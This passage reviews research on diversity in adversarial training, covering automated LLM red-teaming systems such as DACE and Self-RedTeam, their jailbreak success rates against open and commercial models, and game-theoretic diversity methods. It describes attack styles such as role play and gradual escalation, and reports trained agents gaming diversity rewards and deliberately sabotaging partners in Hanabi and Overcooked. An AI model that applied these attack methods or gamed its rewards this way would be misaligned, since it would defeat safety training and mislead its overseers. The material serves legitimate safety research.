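La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid attacks it can already resist, and settles into agreement with itself instead of finding stronger attacks. An attacker with its own weights would also learn to drop attacks that fail, but sharing weights adds interference, because an update for one role also changes the other.

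Suppose a model with only two weights plays both defender and attacker. The defender's update is (2, 1) and the attacker's is (−2, 1). Their sum is (0, 2), so the first weight doesn't change, although each update alone would change it. A small step along the defender's update alone changes the attacker's score in proportion to the inner product of the two updates. That product is 2 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −3, so the step that improves the defender makes the attacker worse.

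The proposed remedy, Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, freezes the original model and gives each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights that only that role trains. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each attacker tried to get the original model to give harmful answers to 100 requests, and GPT-5.4 judged the results. The attackers with separate adapters succeeded 35% of the time at 3 billion parameters and 24% at 7 billion, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers.

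The new attackers were stronger but not clearly more varied. They repeated fewer word sequences, but their attacks were more similar in meaning at the smallest size, less similar at the middle size and about the same at the largest. The comparison also changes two things at once, since Self-RedTeam trains all the model's weights and the new method trains only a few added ones.

Better attackers did not always produce better defenders. At 3 billion parameters, the new defender did better than Self-RedTeam's on all five tests that measure attack success. At 7 billion, it did better on two, worse on two and the same on one, and at 14 billion it did worse on four. If interference were the main limit on self-play, removing it should have helped more consistently.

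The appendix of *Reflections and Fragments*, which has several of the same authors, measures the interference directly. The researchers calculated the update each role would make to a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, then took the cosine of the angle between the two updates. A cosine of −1 means the updates are exactly opposed, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the two-weight example, the cosine is −0.6. On harmful requests, it averaged −0.01, and the updates conflicted in 66% of conversations.

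The conflict is therefore systematic but very small. Applying both updates to the same weights lost about 0.9% of the squared size of their sum. The conflict was nearly six times stronger when training rewarded only the final result of a conversation, and even a small conflict could build up over many updates. With separate adapters, direct interference is zero by construction.

The same appendix helps distinguish interference from a shared blind spot. When the researchers removed the rewards and let each role simply make its own text more likely, the cosine became positive, at 0.06. They conclude that the conflict comes from the opposing rewards and is not a sign of "representational similarity". Separate adapters remove the conflict, but they sit on the same frozen model, so both roles still start with its gaps. The researchers also say that their proof covers only single updates and does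 not imply that training will converge or make the model safe.

Their defenders' results on an unfamiliar kind of attack fit this caution. After training with separate adapters, the Qwen defender's failure rate on held-out mosaic requests fell from 17.0% to 7.7%. Against Crescendo, an existing method that gradually escalates a conversation, its failure rate barely changed, from 28% to 27%, while Gemma's fell from 73% to 61%. Separate weights evidently don't guarantee varied attacks either. Bullwinkel and colleagues also train attacker and defender as adapters, but they stop when the attacker's reward levels off, because further training risks fitting the defender to the attacker's narrow range of strategies.

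### Related agents can still differ

Defenders of competition can reply that agents with a common origin can still become different. Hodel and West's models began as identical copies, and giving them different data was apparently enough to make a group more durable than a single model. GPT-Red's attacks on one defender often failed on some related models. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), researchers trained new opponents against agents that had all learned a version of Laser Tag by self-play, and some of those agents were hard to beat.

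Even the mosaic experiments give mixed support to the idea that one learning method produces one kind of agent. The attackers grew more alike, but the defenders came to differ more in when they refused. By the third turn of a harmful conversation, the trained Qwen defender refused 74% of the time, Gemma 22% and DeepSeek 9%. A shared method can therefore leave agents behaving differently, though these models had different backbones, so the results don't show that closely related models diverge.

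In the calculation with five attackers, this reply means that the 0.1 can change, because training may give one attacker a way to find the flaw that all of them missed at first. That seems right, but two related agents could also come to differ in wording, tactics and refusals and still share the inherited gap.

Shared errors on test questions are also only indirect evidence of weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. Two models may give the same wrong answer about history, but an opponent may have no way to use that error. An opponent can exploit a weakness only if it can find an input that reliably causes a failure that matters. Models that agree on 60% of their wrong answers might each need a different attack, and a single attack might work on every model in a group that rarely agrees.

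Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and come from multiple-choice questions. Showing that similarity itself causes the problems they describe would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which they call an open problem.

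## The case for rewarding differences between agents

An attacker that earns a reward only for success has no reason to keep a second attack that works less well than its first. This is the strongest argument for rewarding variety directly. Take attack A again, which works 80% of the time, and attack B, which works 30% of the time. If the attacker uses A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its expected reward is

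0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*

which keeps rising until *p* is 1 and B has disappeared. If both attacks worked 80% of the time, the reward would be 0.8 whatever *p* was. Keeping B would then cost nothing, but nothing would stop it from drifting out of use.

If the attacker also receives a bonus of 0.5 times the entropy of its choice, using natural logarithms, the best *p* becomes 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so the attacker still uses B 27% of the time. Its success rate falls from 80% to about 67%, but it still has B available when the defender learns to resist A. Competition requires this alternative, and a reward for success alone doesn't ensure it.

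In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) describe a 1995 method, smooth fictitious play, that adds an entropy bonus of this kind. They point out that entropy measures only how random one agent is. Three agents that each play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability have the highest possible entropy, yet they are identical. A reward meant to keep a population varied therefore has to compare its members.

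### Differences in behaviour and differences in results

Behavioural diversity measures differences in what agents do, such as the moves they choose or the positions they reach. Response diversity measures differences in how they score against the same opponents. The two can disagree, as in a population of one rock player and one paper player. The rock player scores (0, −1) against rock and paper respectively, and the paper player scores (1, 0). One way to measure a newcomer's response diversity is the distance from its pair of scores to the nearest pair that a mixture of the existing players could produce.

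| Newcomer | Scores against rock and paper | Distance from existing mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, played with the other hand | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Rock or paper, half the time each | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 |
| Scissors | (−1, 1) | 2.12 |

All three newcomers behave in a new way, but only scissors gets results the population could not already get. Cosmetic differences therefore don't add to response diversity. Neither does a difference that would matter only against an opponent outside the population, such as one that had learned to read left-handed players.

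Perez Nieves and colleagues measure differences in results, despite their paper's title. Balduzzi and colleagues do the same, and this approach grew partly out of their 2019 method.

### Training agents on the opponents they already beat

Balduzzi and colleagues call their method the response to the rectified Nash. It changes one step of PSRO:

1. Compute the Nash equilibrium mixture of the current population, as usual.
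2. Pick out every agent that has a positive weight in the mixture.
3. From each of these, train a new agent against only the members that the original beats or draws with, in proportion to their weights.
4. Add all the new agents to the population.

The quantity that this aims to increase is called effective diversity:

*d* = Σ *pᵢ pⱼ* max(payoff of *i* against *j*, 0)

Here *pᵢ* is agent *i*'s weight in the equilibrium mixture, and the sum runs over all pairs. For rock, paper and scissors, each weight is 1/3 and there are three winning pairings, so *d* = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors leaves *d* at 1/3 if the two copies share the original's weight. If one agent beats all the others, it has all the weight and *d* is 0. Agents outside the equilibrium mixture do not affect *d*, because Balduzzi and colleagues are not interested in agents that only lose in new ways.

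Training agents only where they are already strong can keep them different from one another. Balduzzi and colleagues define a population's gamescape as the set of all results that mixtures of its members can produce, and they prove that enlarging it never makes the population do worse against another population. If rock, paper and scissors are each trained to lose less badly, rock becomes more like scissors, paper more like rock, and scissors more like paper, so all three move towards the middle and the gamescape shrinks. Training each one to win by more moves them apart and enlarges the gamescape.

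They illustrate this with a game in which each agent is a point in a disc. Three evenly spaced points form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the margins of victory grow as the points move outwards. Ordinary PSRO stops as soon as it has any such trio, because the even mixture is an equilibrium. The rectified version keeps pushing the trio outwards, so it can beat a predictable opponent by a larger margin. Exploitability is 0 throughout, so effective diversity rises without removing any weakness.

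Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games about dividing limited resources. In Colonel Blotto, each player spreads 10 coins over three areas. The player with more coins in an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. Differentiable Lotto is a related, smooth game in which players place servers to attract nine customers. The researchers compared each pair of methods by having the two final populations play their equilibrium mixtures against each other. The rectified method beat self-play and two ordinary versions of PSRO across a wide range of training budgets. In Lotto, it was also the only method whose gamescape grew at every step.

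These tests compare populations with one another, so they would not reveal a weakness that all the methods failed to fix. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every agent has its own narrow flaw, their method can fill the population with specialists that each exploit only one opponent.

Perez Nieves and colleagues give a more damaging example, which they take from earlier work. Add a fourth strategy to rock-paper-scissors that beats each of the other three, but only by 0.4. Against the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, it scores 0.4 and everything else scores 0, so ordinary PSRO finds it. Under the rectified method, rock trains only against rock and scissors. Another rock player averages 0.5 against those two, while the fourth strategy averages 0.4, so training returns rock. The same happens to paper and scissors, and the population never finds the strategy that beats all of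 its members. (The formula in Balduzzi and colleagues' pseudocode allows another reading, in which the new agent faces everyone but its losses count as zero. On that reading, the fourth strategy scores 0.4 and the others 1/3, so the method would find it.)

### The determinantal measure

Perez Nieves and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing between building on strengths and repairing weaknesses. They treat each agent's row in the payoff table M as a vector with one coordinate per opponent, and define the similarity of two agents as the inner product of their vectors. The matrix of all these similarities is L = MMᵀ.

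They then imagine drawing a random subset of the population. The probability of each subset is proportional to the determinant of the part of L that belongs to it, which equals the squared volume that the subset's arrows span. Arrows that point in nearly the same direction span little volume, so they rarely appear together. This kind of lottery is a determinantal point process, and physicists first used it for particles that repel one another. The diversity of the population is the average number of agents drawn:

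diversity = Tr(I − (L + I)⁻¹)

where I is the identity matrix and Tr adds up the entries on the diagonal.

Suppose there are two agents whose arrows have length 1 and inner product *c*. The empty subset has weight 1, each agent alone has weight 1, and the pair has weight 1 − *c*². The average number drawn is therefore

(1 + 1 + 2(1 − *c*²)) / (4 − *c*²) = (4 − 2*c*²) / (4 − *c*²)

If the arrows are identical, *c* = 1 and the pair never appears. The three remaining outcomes are equally likely and contain 0, 1 and 1 agents, so the diversity is 2/3. If the arrows are orthogonal, *c* = 0, all four outcomes are equally likely and the diversity is 1. One agent alone has a diversity of 1/2, so adding a copy raises it by only 1/6, while adding an orthogonal agent raises it by 1/2.

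The formula uses only the square of *c*, so two agents with exactly opposite strengths get the same score as two copies. If one agent wins exactly where the other loses, *c* is −1 and the pair scores 2/3.

A simpler measure would be the rank of the table, the number of rows left after removing those that are combinations of others. Perez Nieves and colleagues reject it because it treats small differences like large ones. A player who chooses rock 99% of the time and one who chooses it 98% of the time, with scissors otherwise, can add as much to the rank as two players with nothing in common. Their own measure barely rises in that case. (They also state that, with rows of length 1, diversity can't exceed half the rank. The identical pair breaks that limit, since its rank is 1 and its score 2/3, but half the number of agents is a valid limit.)

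Diverse PSRO adds this measure to the goal of each new agent:

payoff against the opponents' mixture + τ × diversity of the population with the new agent in it

The weight τ sets how much payoff the designer will give up for variety. Suppose the population has one agent, and the designer can add either a copy that earns 0.5 or an orthogonal agent that earns 0.4. The orthogonal agent adds 1/3 more diversity than the copy, so it scores higher if τ is above 0.3. Perez Nieves and colleagues prove that a related method, which averages over past play, converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if τ shrinks to zero, so the diversity bonus guides the search without changing where it ends up.

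Perez Nieves and colleagues tested Diverse PSRO on payoff tables from 28 games. One table came from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, and recorded how 888 trained agents performed against one another. On that table, Diverse PSRO reached the lowest exploitability of the methods compared, with a population of about 50. Across the 28 games, it did at least as well as the other versions of PSRO, and its exploitability came close to zero in almost all of them. They report that the other methods tended to get stuck rediscovering strategies they already had.

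In these tests, however, a "new" agent was a mixture of agents already in the table, so the method had to choose well among known strategies, which is easier than inventing one. The tests also could not have detected a weakness that none of the 888 agents exploited.

Another experiment did allow agents to discover new strategies. Players choose points on a plane with seven hills, and a population has to cover all seven to avoid exploitation. Ordinary PSRO and the rectified method both failed to do this, while Diverse PSRO found all seven hills and brought exploitability to zero. It was also less exploitable than either of the other methods in Colonel Blotto. These are good results for Diverse PSRO, though both games have strategy spaces small enough to map.

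### Rewards for novel text

Most diversity rewards for language models depend on the text of an attack, not on a table of results. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that reward an attacker for wording or meaning unlike what it has written before. These methods compare meanings using embeddings, the same kind of number lists that Liu and colleagues used to measure variety.

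A simple version might give the attacker 1 point for success plus half of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the attack's similarity to the closest earlier one. A successful exact copy would score 1, and a successful attack with a similarity of 0.4 would score 1.3. The attacker then has an incentive to try new attacks even while its usual one still works.

A new topic or a paraphrase also lowers the similarity, so an attacker can collect the bonus while repeating one trick. Yu and colleagues make the same criticism of a recent system that penalizes similar text in a contest between attacker and defender.

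### Grids of attack types

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, sorts attacks by type of harm and style of attack, not by wording. Its archive is a grid with one axis for each. A language model rewrites an attack from the archive to fit a chosen cell, and the new version replaces the attack already there if it works better.

In the grid, an attack competes only with attacks of the same style on the same subject. If the best role-play attack works 80% of the time and the best slang attack works 30% of the time, the slang attack still keeps its place. This kind of search comes from evolutionary computing, where researchers call it quality-diversity. Perez Nieves and colleagues object that researchers often define difference by hand for each task.

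Rainbow Teaming also searches against a fixed target. DACE combines a similar grid with a defender that learns, and is the most developed attempt so far to reward variety in that setting.

### How DACE works

DACE uses 12 categories of harm, such as fraud and other non-violent crimes, privacy violations and election misinformation, and the 10 styles from Rainbow Teaming, which include role play, technical jargon and hypothetical framing. Together they make 120 cells. Training goes as follows:

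1. The attacker learns from about 40,000 written examples, half harmful and half benign. Each contains some reasoning, a declaration of one category and one style, and a rewritten request.
2. The defender stays fixed while the attacker trains for 15 steps with GRPO, writing four rewrites per request. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, labels the results.
3. The attacker stays fixed while the defender trains for 15 steps. Each batch contains 64 new attacks and 32 old ones from a replay pool.
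4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for 10 rounds.

The attacker earns points for beating the defender and for using the required format, plus a coverage reward for attacks from neglected cells. The coverage reward compares how much an attack would raise the entropy of the archive with the most that any attack could raise it:

coverage reward = max(0, entropy gain from this attack / largest gain available from any cell)

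In a grid of three cells that hold 6, 3 and 1 attacks, adding one to the emptiest cell raises the entropy by 0.097, the largest gain available, so it earns a reward of 1. Adding one to the middle cell raises the entropy by 0.019 and earns 0.19. Adding one to the fullest cell lowers the entropy and earns 0. With 60, 30 and 10 attacks, the largest gain shrinks to 0.013, and an unscaled reward would shrink with it. Dividing by the largest gain keeps the three rewards almost the same, at 1, 0.22 and 0.

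A successful attack gets the full coverage reward and an unsuccessful one gets half, because Yu and colleagues want the attacker to keep exploring cells where it hasn't yet succeeded. Under GRPO, the attacker would normally learn nothing from four failed attacks on a request. With the half reward, if one of them falls in the emptiest cell and the others in full ones, that attack gets an extra 0.5, and the advantages become +1.73 for it and −0.58 for each of the others.

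This also gives the bonus more influence than its size suggests. Yu and colleagues describe coverage as a minor term beside the reward for success, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group where every attack fails, a bonus of 0.05 would therefore produce the same advantages as a bonus of 0.5. Because the archive stores only successful attacks, failures never fill a cell, and an attacker could keep earning the half reward in a cell where it never succeeds. The method can therefore be criticized for rewarding bad play.

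### The replay pool

The replay pool is there to stop the defender from forgetting. Each successful attack enters it with a record of *s* = 1 success and *f* = 0 failures. DACE treats the attack's current chance of success as unknown and describes it with a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Its average is

(1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *f*)

A new entry therefore starts at 2/3. If the defender resists the attack once, the estimate falls to 1/2, and if it resists again, the estimate falls to 2/5. DACE discards an entry only when the estimate is below 0.45 and the record contains more than two trials, so one lucky refusal isn't enough to remove it. At the start of each round, DACE multiplies both counts by 0.9, because old results are weaker evidence about a defender that has since changed.

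DACE chooses what to replay by drawing a random value from each entry's distribution and taking the 32 entries with the highest values. An attack with one success and one failure has the same average as one with ten of each, so a pool that ranked attacks by that single score would treat them alike. But the first attack's distribution is about twice as wide, which makes it more likely to produce a high draw and be tested again.

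### Whether DACE's defenders are safer

Yu and colleagues compared DACE with Self-RedTeam and with MAGIC, the system by Wen and colleagues that DACE builds on. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 adversarial requests from WildJailbreak. Yu and colleagues did not use the last two judges to train DACE for this comparison.

| Judge | Original model | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | DACE |
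|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, also the training judge | 70.1% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 56.8% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 40.1% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

By the training judge's labels, attacks succeed almost two-thirds less often against DACE than against MAGIC. Over three training runs of each, DACE averaged 6.9% and MAGIC 19.7%, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. By GPT-4o's labels, however, the two defenders differ by only 10 requests in 2,000. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the very low figures come from using the same judge for training and testing, and they base their argument on the ranking instead. Across two models, two outside judges and six measures of attack success, DACE did better than MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons, tied one and lost one. The ranking therefore holds up, but on this benchmark the size of the improvement depends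 heavily on the judge.

They also replaced the judge used in training. A defender trained with WildGuard and tested with Qwen3Guard failed on 7.4% of the same requests, so the method doesn't depend on one particular judge. However, this defender complied with 95.2% of harmless requests that look like attacks, instead of 99.4%.

The evidence for DACE is stronger in tests with outside attackers. Yu and colleagues tested three defenders against five automated attack methods and the plain requests, with GPT-4o as judge. DACE had the lowest attack success rate in all 18 comparisons. Its average lead over MAGIC was 4.3 percentage points on the smaller Qwen model, 6.9 on the larger one and 11.3 on Llama. Against the strongest attacker, which builds a library of strategies as it goes, the smaller Qwen model failed on 42.8% of requests after training with DACE and 54.7% after training with MAGIC.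 Each of these figures comes from a single training run.

The two systems' attackers differ more than their defenders. On four models that neither system had trained against, DACE's final attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on average. MAGIC's final attacker succeeded 14.3% of the time, less than the 33.5% of an attacker with no training at all. MAGIC's attacker seems to have adapted so closely to its own opponent that it became worse at beating others, which a diversity reward should help prevent.

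Yu and colleagues also placed DACE's attacker inside four automated search methods aimed at two closed commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In all eight combinations, it beat an untrained attacker by 4 to 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points when each attacker had one attempt. They conclude that it had learned a broad range of starting points rather than one good phrase. The larger lead in points overstates the support for that explanation, because searching raises every attacker's success rate. On GPT-5.5, DACE's attacker succeeded twice as often as the untrained one with a single attempt, and 1.4 to 2.1 times as often inside the searches.

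### What the coverage reward contributes

The best evidence for the view that variety needs a reward comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues trained DACE without its coverage reward. They kept the same grid, declarations and replay pool, and the defender still learned. By the end, successful attacks occupied about 35% of the cells, with an entropy of 2.49 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 12 cells. With the reward, they occupied every cell, with an entropy of 4.32 nats, equivalent to an even spread over about 75 cells.

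As expected, the attacker filled more cells when it was rewarded for doing so. The result without that reward matters more, because the attacker did not stay varied even with a learning defender and a complete list of alternatives. This result comes from a single run on one model, but it fits the argument that rewarding success alone does not maintain variety.

The defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak also fell, from 19.8% with MAGIC to 17.8% after adding the replay pool, 15.0% after adding the grid, and 6.8% after adding the coverage reward. Yu and colleagues caution that adding the components in a different order could change how much of the improvement is credited to each. All four figures come from the training judge. When GPT-4o is the judge, the failure rate is almost the same for MAGIC and the version with all three additions.

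The two additions to training seem to solve different problems, since a varied attacker alone was not enough to keep the defender resistant to earlier attacks. Without the replay pool, attacks still reached 99% of the cells, but attacks from around step 100 succeeded 24.5% of the time against the final defender, compared with 7.3% in the full system.

The variety of DACE's attacks at any one time is less impressive. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the cells and MAGIC's covered 46%, but their entropies were 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to an even spread over about 32 and 29 cells. Most of DACE's extra cells must therefore have held very few attacks. The replay pool was much more evenly filled, equivalent to about 74 cells, so much of the variety in DACE's defender's training probably came from attacks collected over time. MAGIC's attacker did not have to declare a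 cell, and a separate classifier assigned its attacks to cells afterwards. Attacks that fitted no cell were not counted, so the comparison leaves out any variety outside the grid.

### Whether the declared strategies are real

DACE gives the coverage reward according to the cell that the attacker declares, so an attacker could declare a rare cell and write its usual attack. Yu and colleagues checked for this by having a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of training steps 100, 200 and 300. Its labels matched the declared category and style for 94.2%, 96.4% and 95.3% of attacks, respectively. Agreement would probably have fallen if the attacker had been learning to declare false cells. The mismatched attacks were also spread over the grid and received no more coverage reward than the rest, which suggests they were borderline cases rather than attempts to gain reward.

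They kept this classifier out of the reward, because an attacker that earned points for agreement would learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes.

The audit resolves the concern about false labels, but it doesn't show whether different cells contain different weaknesses. One axis of the grid is the subject of the request, so a role-play attack about fraud and a role-play attack about elections count as two strategies, even if they succeed for the same reason. An attacker that used a single style equally often on all 12 subjects would have an entropy of 2.48, nearly the same as that of the run without the coverage reward. That run occupied about 42 cells, so it must have used several styles, but the total can't show how much of its variety came from styles and how much from subjects.

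### Weaknesses that nobody has listed

A more basic objection is that a designer can list only the kinds of attack that people already know about. If a defender has a weakness that fits none of the 120 cells, filling every cell may not expose it.

Yu and colleagues reply that the grid affects only the attacker's reward, so the attacker can still write attacks that fit no cell. Such an attack earns no coverage reward, but it can still succeed, earn the reward for success and enter the defender's training. If someone discovers a new style, they can add it to the grid, and its empty cells will immediately carry the highest coverage reward. Yu and colleagues have not tested adding a new style to the grid.

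They are right that such attacks remain possible, but they understate the pressure against them. The attacker's instructions require it to choose exactly one category and one style from the list, all its initial examples do so, and it loses points if it declares anything else. An attacker that found a new kind of attack would have to label it with a listed category and style to avoid the penalty.

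Attacks spread over several turns partly test whether DACE's training protects against attacks outside its grid, because every cell in the grid describes a single message. Yu and colleagues used a method that tries ten strategies per request, and it broke the original Qwen model on 94.9% of 158 requests, the MAGIC defender on 85.4% and the DACE defender on 79.1%. Training on the grid's wide range of attacks gave some protection against a kind it didn't include, but the defender still failed on most requests.

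Measures based on results don't need a list of differences to look for. The determinantal measure counts any difference in how agents score, even one that nobody has named. But it detects only differences that current opponents bring out. Suppose two agents beat every member of the population by the same margins, but one of them would lose to an opponent that nobody has trained yet. Their payoff rows are identical, so the measure treats them as copies. A high score on either kind of measure therefore doesn't guarantee low exploitability.

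Supporters can still argue that variety improves the odds of finding an unlisted attack. If a diversity reward made a one-in-a-million attack a hundred times as common, its chance of appearing among Self-RedTeam's 13,000 attacks would rise from about 1.3% to about 73%, and the ordinary reward could then reinforce it. This requires the unknown attack to be similar to something the diversity reward already favours. The diversity reward will not help if the attacker's lineage leaves it unable to write the attack at all.

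## The case that enforced differences can be imposed weakness

A diversity bonus can reward an agent for playing badly. Suppose an agent maximizes its win rate plus *w* times a diversity score, and it can learn either of two policies. Policy A wins 60% of its games and has a diversity score of 0.1. Policy B wins 45% and has a diversity score of 0.9. Their totals are

A: 0.60 + 0.1*w*

B: 0.45 + 0.9*w*

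B has the higher total when 0.8*w* is more than 0.15, so the agent prefers B once *w* exceeds 0.1875. If B loses more often because it is trying something the others will have to learn to beat, the population may benefit. But B may just be making unusual mistakes, in which case the bonus has produced imposed weakness, a difference that comes from making some agents play worse without exposing any new weakness in the others.

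Measuring diversity by results can still reward weakness. If a player who resigns every game joins a population of rock, paper and scissors, it scores −1 against each of them. Yet the population's diversity doubles from 1.5 to 3 under the determinantal measure of Perez Nieves and colleagues, because no other member has a similar pattern of results. Diverse PSRO also takes payoff into account, so it would select the resigner over a second rock player only if the weight on diversity were above 0.75. Balduzzi and colleagues' effective diversity would stay at 1/3, because the resigner has zero probability in the equilibrium mixture.

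### Sabotage in Hanabi

The clearest documented case of imposed weakness comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players try to stack cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, and the team scores one point per stacked card, up to 25. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they rely on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. The team loses one of its three lives each time someone plays a wrong card, and it scores 0 if it loses all three.

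Teams playing Hanabi can develop different conventions for what a hint means. Researchers want agents with varied conventions so they can test whether other agents cooperate well with strangers. One way to get them is to reward a new agent for doing well with copies of itself and badly with an existing agent. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (Cui, Lupu and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple version of this reward. In three-quarters of games, the new agent played with itself and earned the normal reward. In the rest, it played with the existing agent and earned the negative of the normal reward.

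Suppose the new agent scores 24 with itself and 10 with the existing agent. The average reward is then 0.75 × 24 − 0.25 × 10 = 15.5. If it finds a convention that the existing agent misunderstands, so that they score only 2 together, the average rises to 17.5. But if it can recognize the existing agent and deliberately ruin the game, so that they score 0, the average is 18. Sabotage therefore gives a higher reward than real incompatibility, and it is probably easier to learn.

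The agents did learn to sabotage. Cui and colleagues counted how often an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. They compared the simple reward with their own method, ADVERSITY, using four existing agents.

| Existing agent | Sabotages per game, simple reward | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY | Joint score, simple reward | Joint score, ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
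| Rank Bot, which favours number hints | 2.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 1.94 |
| Color Bot, which favours colour hints | 1.14 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.98 |
| Clone Bot, trained on human games | 2.17 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 7.48 |
| OBL, trained to avoid arbitrary conventions | 2.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 9.07 |

Both kinds of new agent scored about 24 when playing with copies of themselves, so the saboteurs could play well. The saboteurs also sabotaged games with agents they had not trained against, an average of 1.57 times per game. They had apparently learned to detect whether their partner was a copy of themselves. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) calls the signals that make this possible "handshakes". The lower figure for Color Bot understates the problem, because the agent trained against it often played cards blindly, which was bad play but did not meet the strict definition of sabotage.

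### How ADVERSITY removes the incentive

ADVERSITY keeps the new agent from learning who its partner is. At each turn during training:

1. The agent chooses an action from what it has seen of the game so far.
2. The system picks a partner for this one decision. It picks the existing agent with a probability that starts at 0.25, and otherwise a copy of the new agent.
3. It draws a new set of hidden cards that fits the game so far. If the partner is the existing agent, it assumes that the existing agent made all the earlier moves. Otherwise, it assumes that an earlier version of the new agent made them.
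4. It plays the action and the partner's reply in this imagined game. The reward counts as positive if the partner is a copy and negative if it is the existing agent.
5. The real game continues from the agent's action, and the system picks a partner again at the next turn.

A move that loses the team *c* points with any partner changes the reward by an average of −0.75*c* + 0.25*c* = −0.5*c*, so the agent no longer benefits from playing badly on purpose. A hint that gains *g* points with a copy but loses *c* with the existing agent adds 0.75*g* + 0.25*c*. The agent therefore gains by finding hints that its copies understand and the existing agent does not.

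Training repeats this over seven levels, each using the beliefs learned at the level below. The chance of drawing the existing agent falls by 0.08 per level until it reaches zero, so the final agents get no reward for being incompatible with it. Their conventions still differed from the existing agent's, which suggests that the conventions were good ways to play, not just ways to earn a bonus.

Scores with other partners support this. The ADVERSITY agent trained against Rank Bot used colour hints to mark playable cards. It scored about 2 with Rank Bot but about 20 with both Color Bot and OBL. The saboteur trained against Rank Bot scored about 1 or less with all three. In games with the existing agents where all three lives were lost, the saboteurs caused an average of 2.67 of the losses, while the ADVERSITY agents caused 1.42, about half.

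Cui and colleagues say that ADVERSITY requires so much computation that it is hard to produce many agents with it. Separate runs also did not always find the same conventions. Agents from different runs against Rank Bot scored 24.09 when playing together, but those from different runs against OBL scored only 8.33.

### Sabotage in later methods

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, found that sabotage persisted in CoMeDi, a later method designed to prevent it. In a small kitchen from the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, CoMeDi's agents scored 220 with copies of themselves and 2 with each other. They scored so low together because they stood in front of the plate dispenser so that their partners couldn't finish any dishes, but the gap in scores could be mistaken for strong evidence of different strategies.

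In another game, Lauffer and colleagues also added a square where both players lost points whenever either stood on it. Neither player had a good reason to go there, but a CoMeDi agent quickly learned to do so when it played with a different agent.

As a remedy, Lauffer and colleagues require each agent to be a best response to at least one possible partner. This rules out agents that ruin every game but allows those that use unusual but workable conventions. In the same kitchen, agents trained this way scored 240 both with copies of themselves and with each other. The researchers conclude that the kitchen allows very little real diversity, and that the earlier incompatibility was sabotage.

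Another of their tests complicates that conclusion. Under the same requirement, they trained an adversary against an agent that had learned by self-play in this kitchen. The agent expected its partner to walk around it clockwise. When the adversary went anticlockwise, the two got in each other's way and the score fell from 240 to 4.6. Both directions are reasonable, so this was a real weakness. The new agents may therefore have scored well in mixed teams because they had learned to handle each other's habits, not because they had none.

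Other researchers have also reduced sabotage without eliminating it. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured how often agents ended games early when paired with others in populations of eight. Its method simulates extra games from many points in each real one. It produced less sabotage than CoMeDi and scored similarly in self-play.

### What carries over to competition

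Sabotage works in Hanabi because both players share a score, so an agent can lower its partner's score by ruining the game for both. In a zero-sum game, an agent that deliberately plays badly helps its opponent. Lauffer and colleagues show that their requirement changes nothing for an ordinary attacker there, because minimizing the defender's score is already a best response.

Only the part of the lesson about the bonus carries over. An agent that earns points for being different may give up wins to collect them, even if the underlying game is zero-sum. The best-response requirement would then help by excluding a player who always resigns, because some other move always does better, while allowing one who always plays rock, which is the best response to scissors.

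A competitive agent can also collect a bonus without sabotaging anyone. For example, an attacker rewarded for unusual text may write attacks that are new but never work. DACE runs some of this risk because it gives a half reward for failed attacks.

### A floor on performance

One remedy is to ask for as much diversity as possible among agents that still perform well. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, state this as

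maximize diversity, subject to each policy's score ≥ α × the best score

where α is a number between 0 and 1. DOMiNO trains one policy on the task reward alone and uses its score as the estimate of the best. Each of the others receives a mixture of the task reward and a reward for behaving unlike its nearest neighbour. If a policy falls below the floor, training increases the weight on its task reward, and if it is above the floor, training decreases that weight.

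This differs from choosing a smaller bonus because a floor can select a policy that no fixed weight would. Suppose there is also a policy C that wins 55% of its games and has a diversity score of 0.3. With a fixed weight, the agent never chooses C, because A has a higher total than C when *w* is below 0.1875, B does when *w* is above 0.1875, and both do when *w* is exactly 0.1875. A floor at 90% of A's win rate, or 54%, rules out B and makes C the most diverse policy allowed. Zahavy and colleagues saw a similar pattern in experiments where changing a fixed weight made training jump from almost all diversity to almost all performance.

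With α set to 0.9, DOMiNO found ten ways for a simulated walker to stand, including on either leg and with its legs apart. This variety also helped when the researchers changed the walker's body or surroundings. They tried every policy in the set and kept the one that did best. Under large changes, that policy scored 1.5 to 2 times as much as a single policy trained for performance alone.

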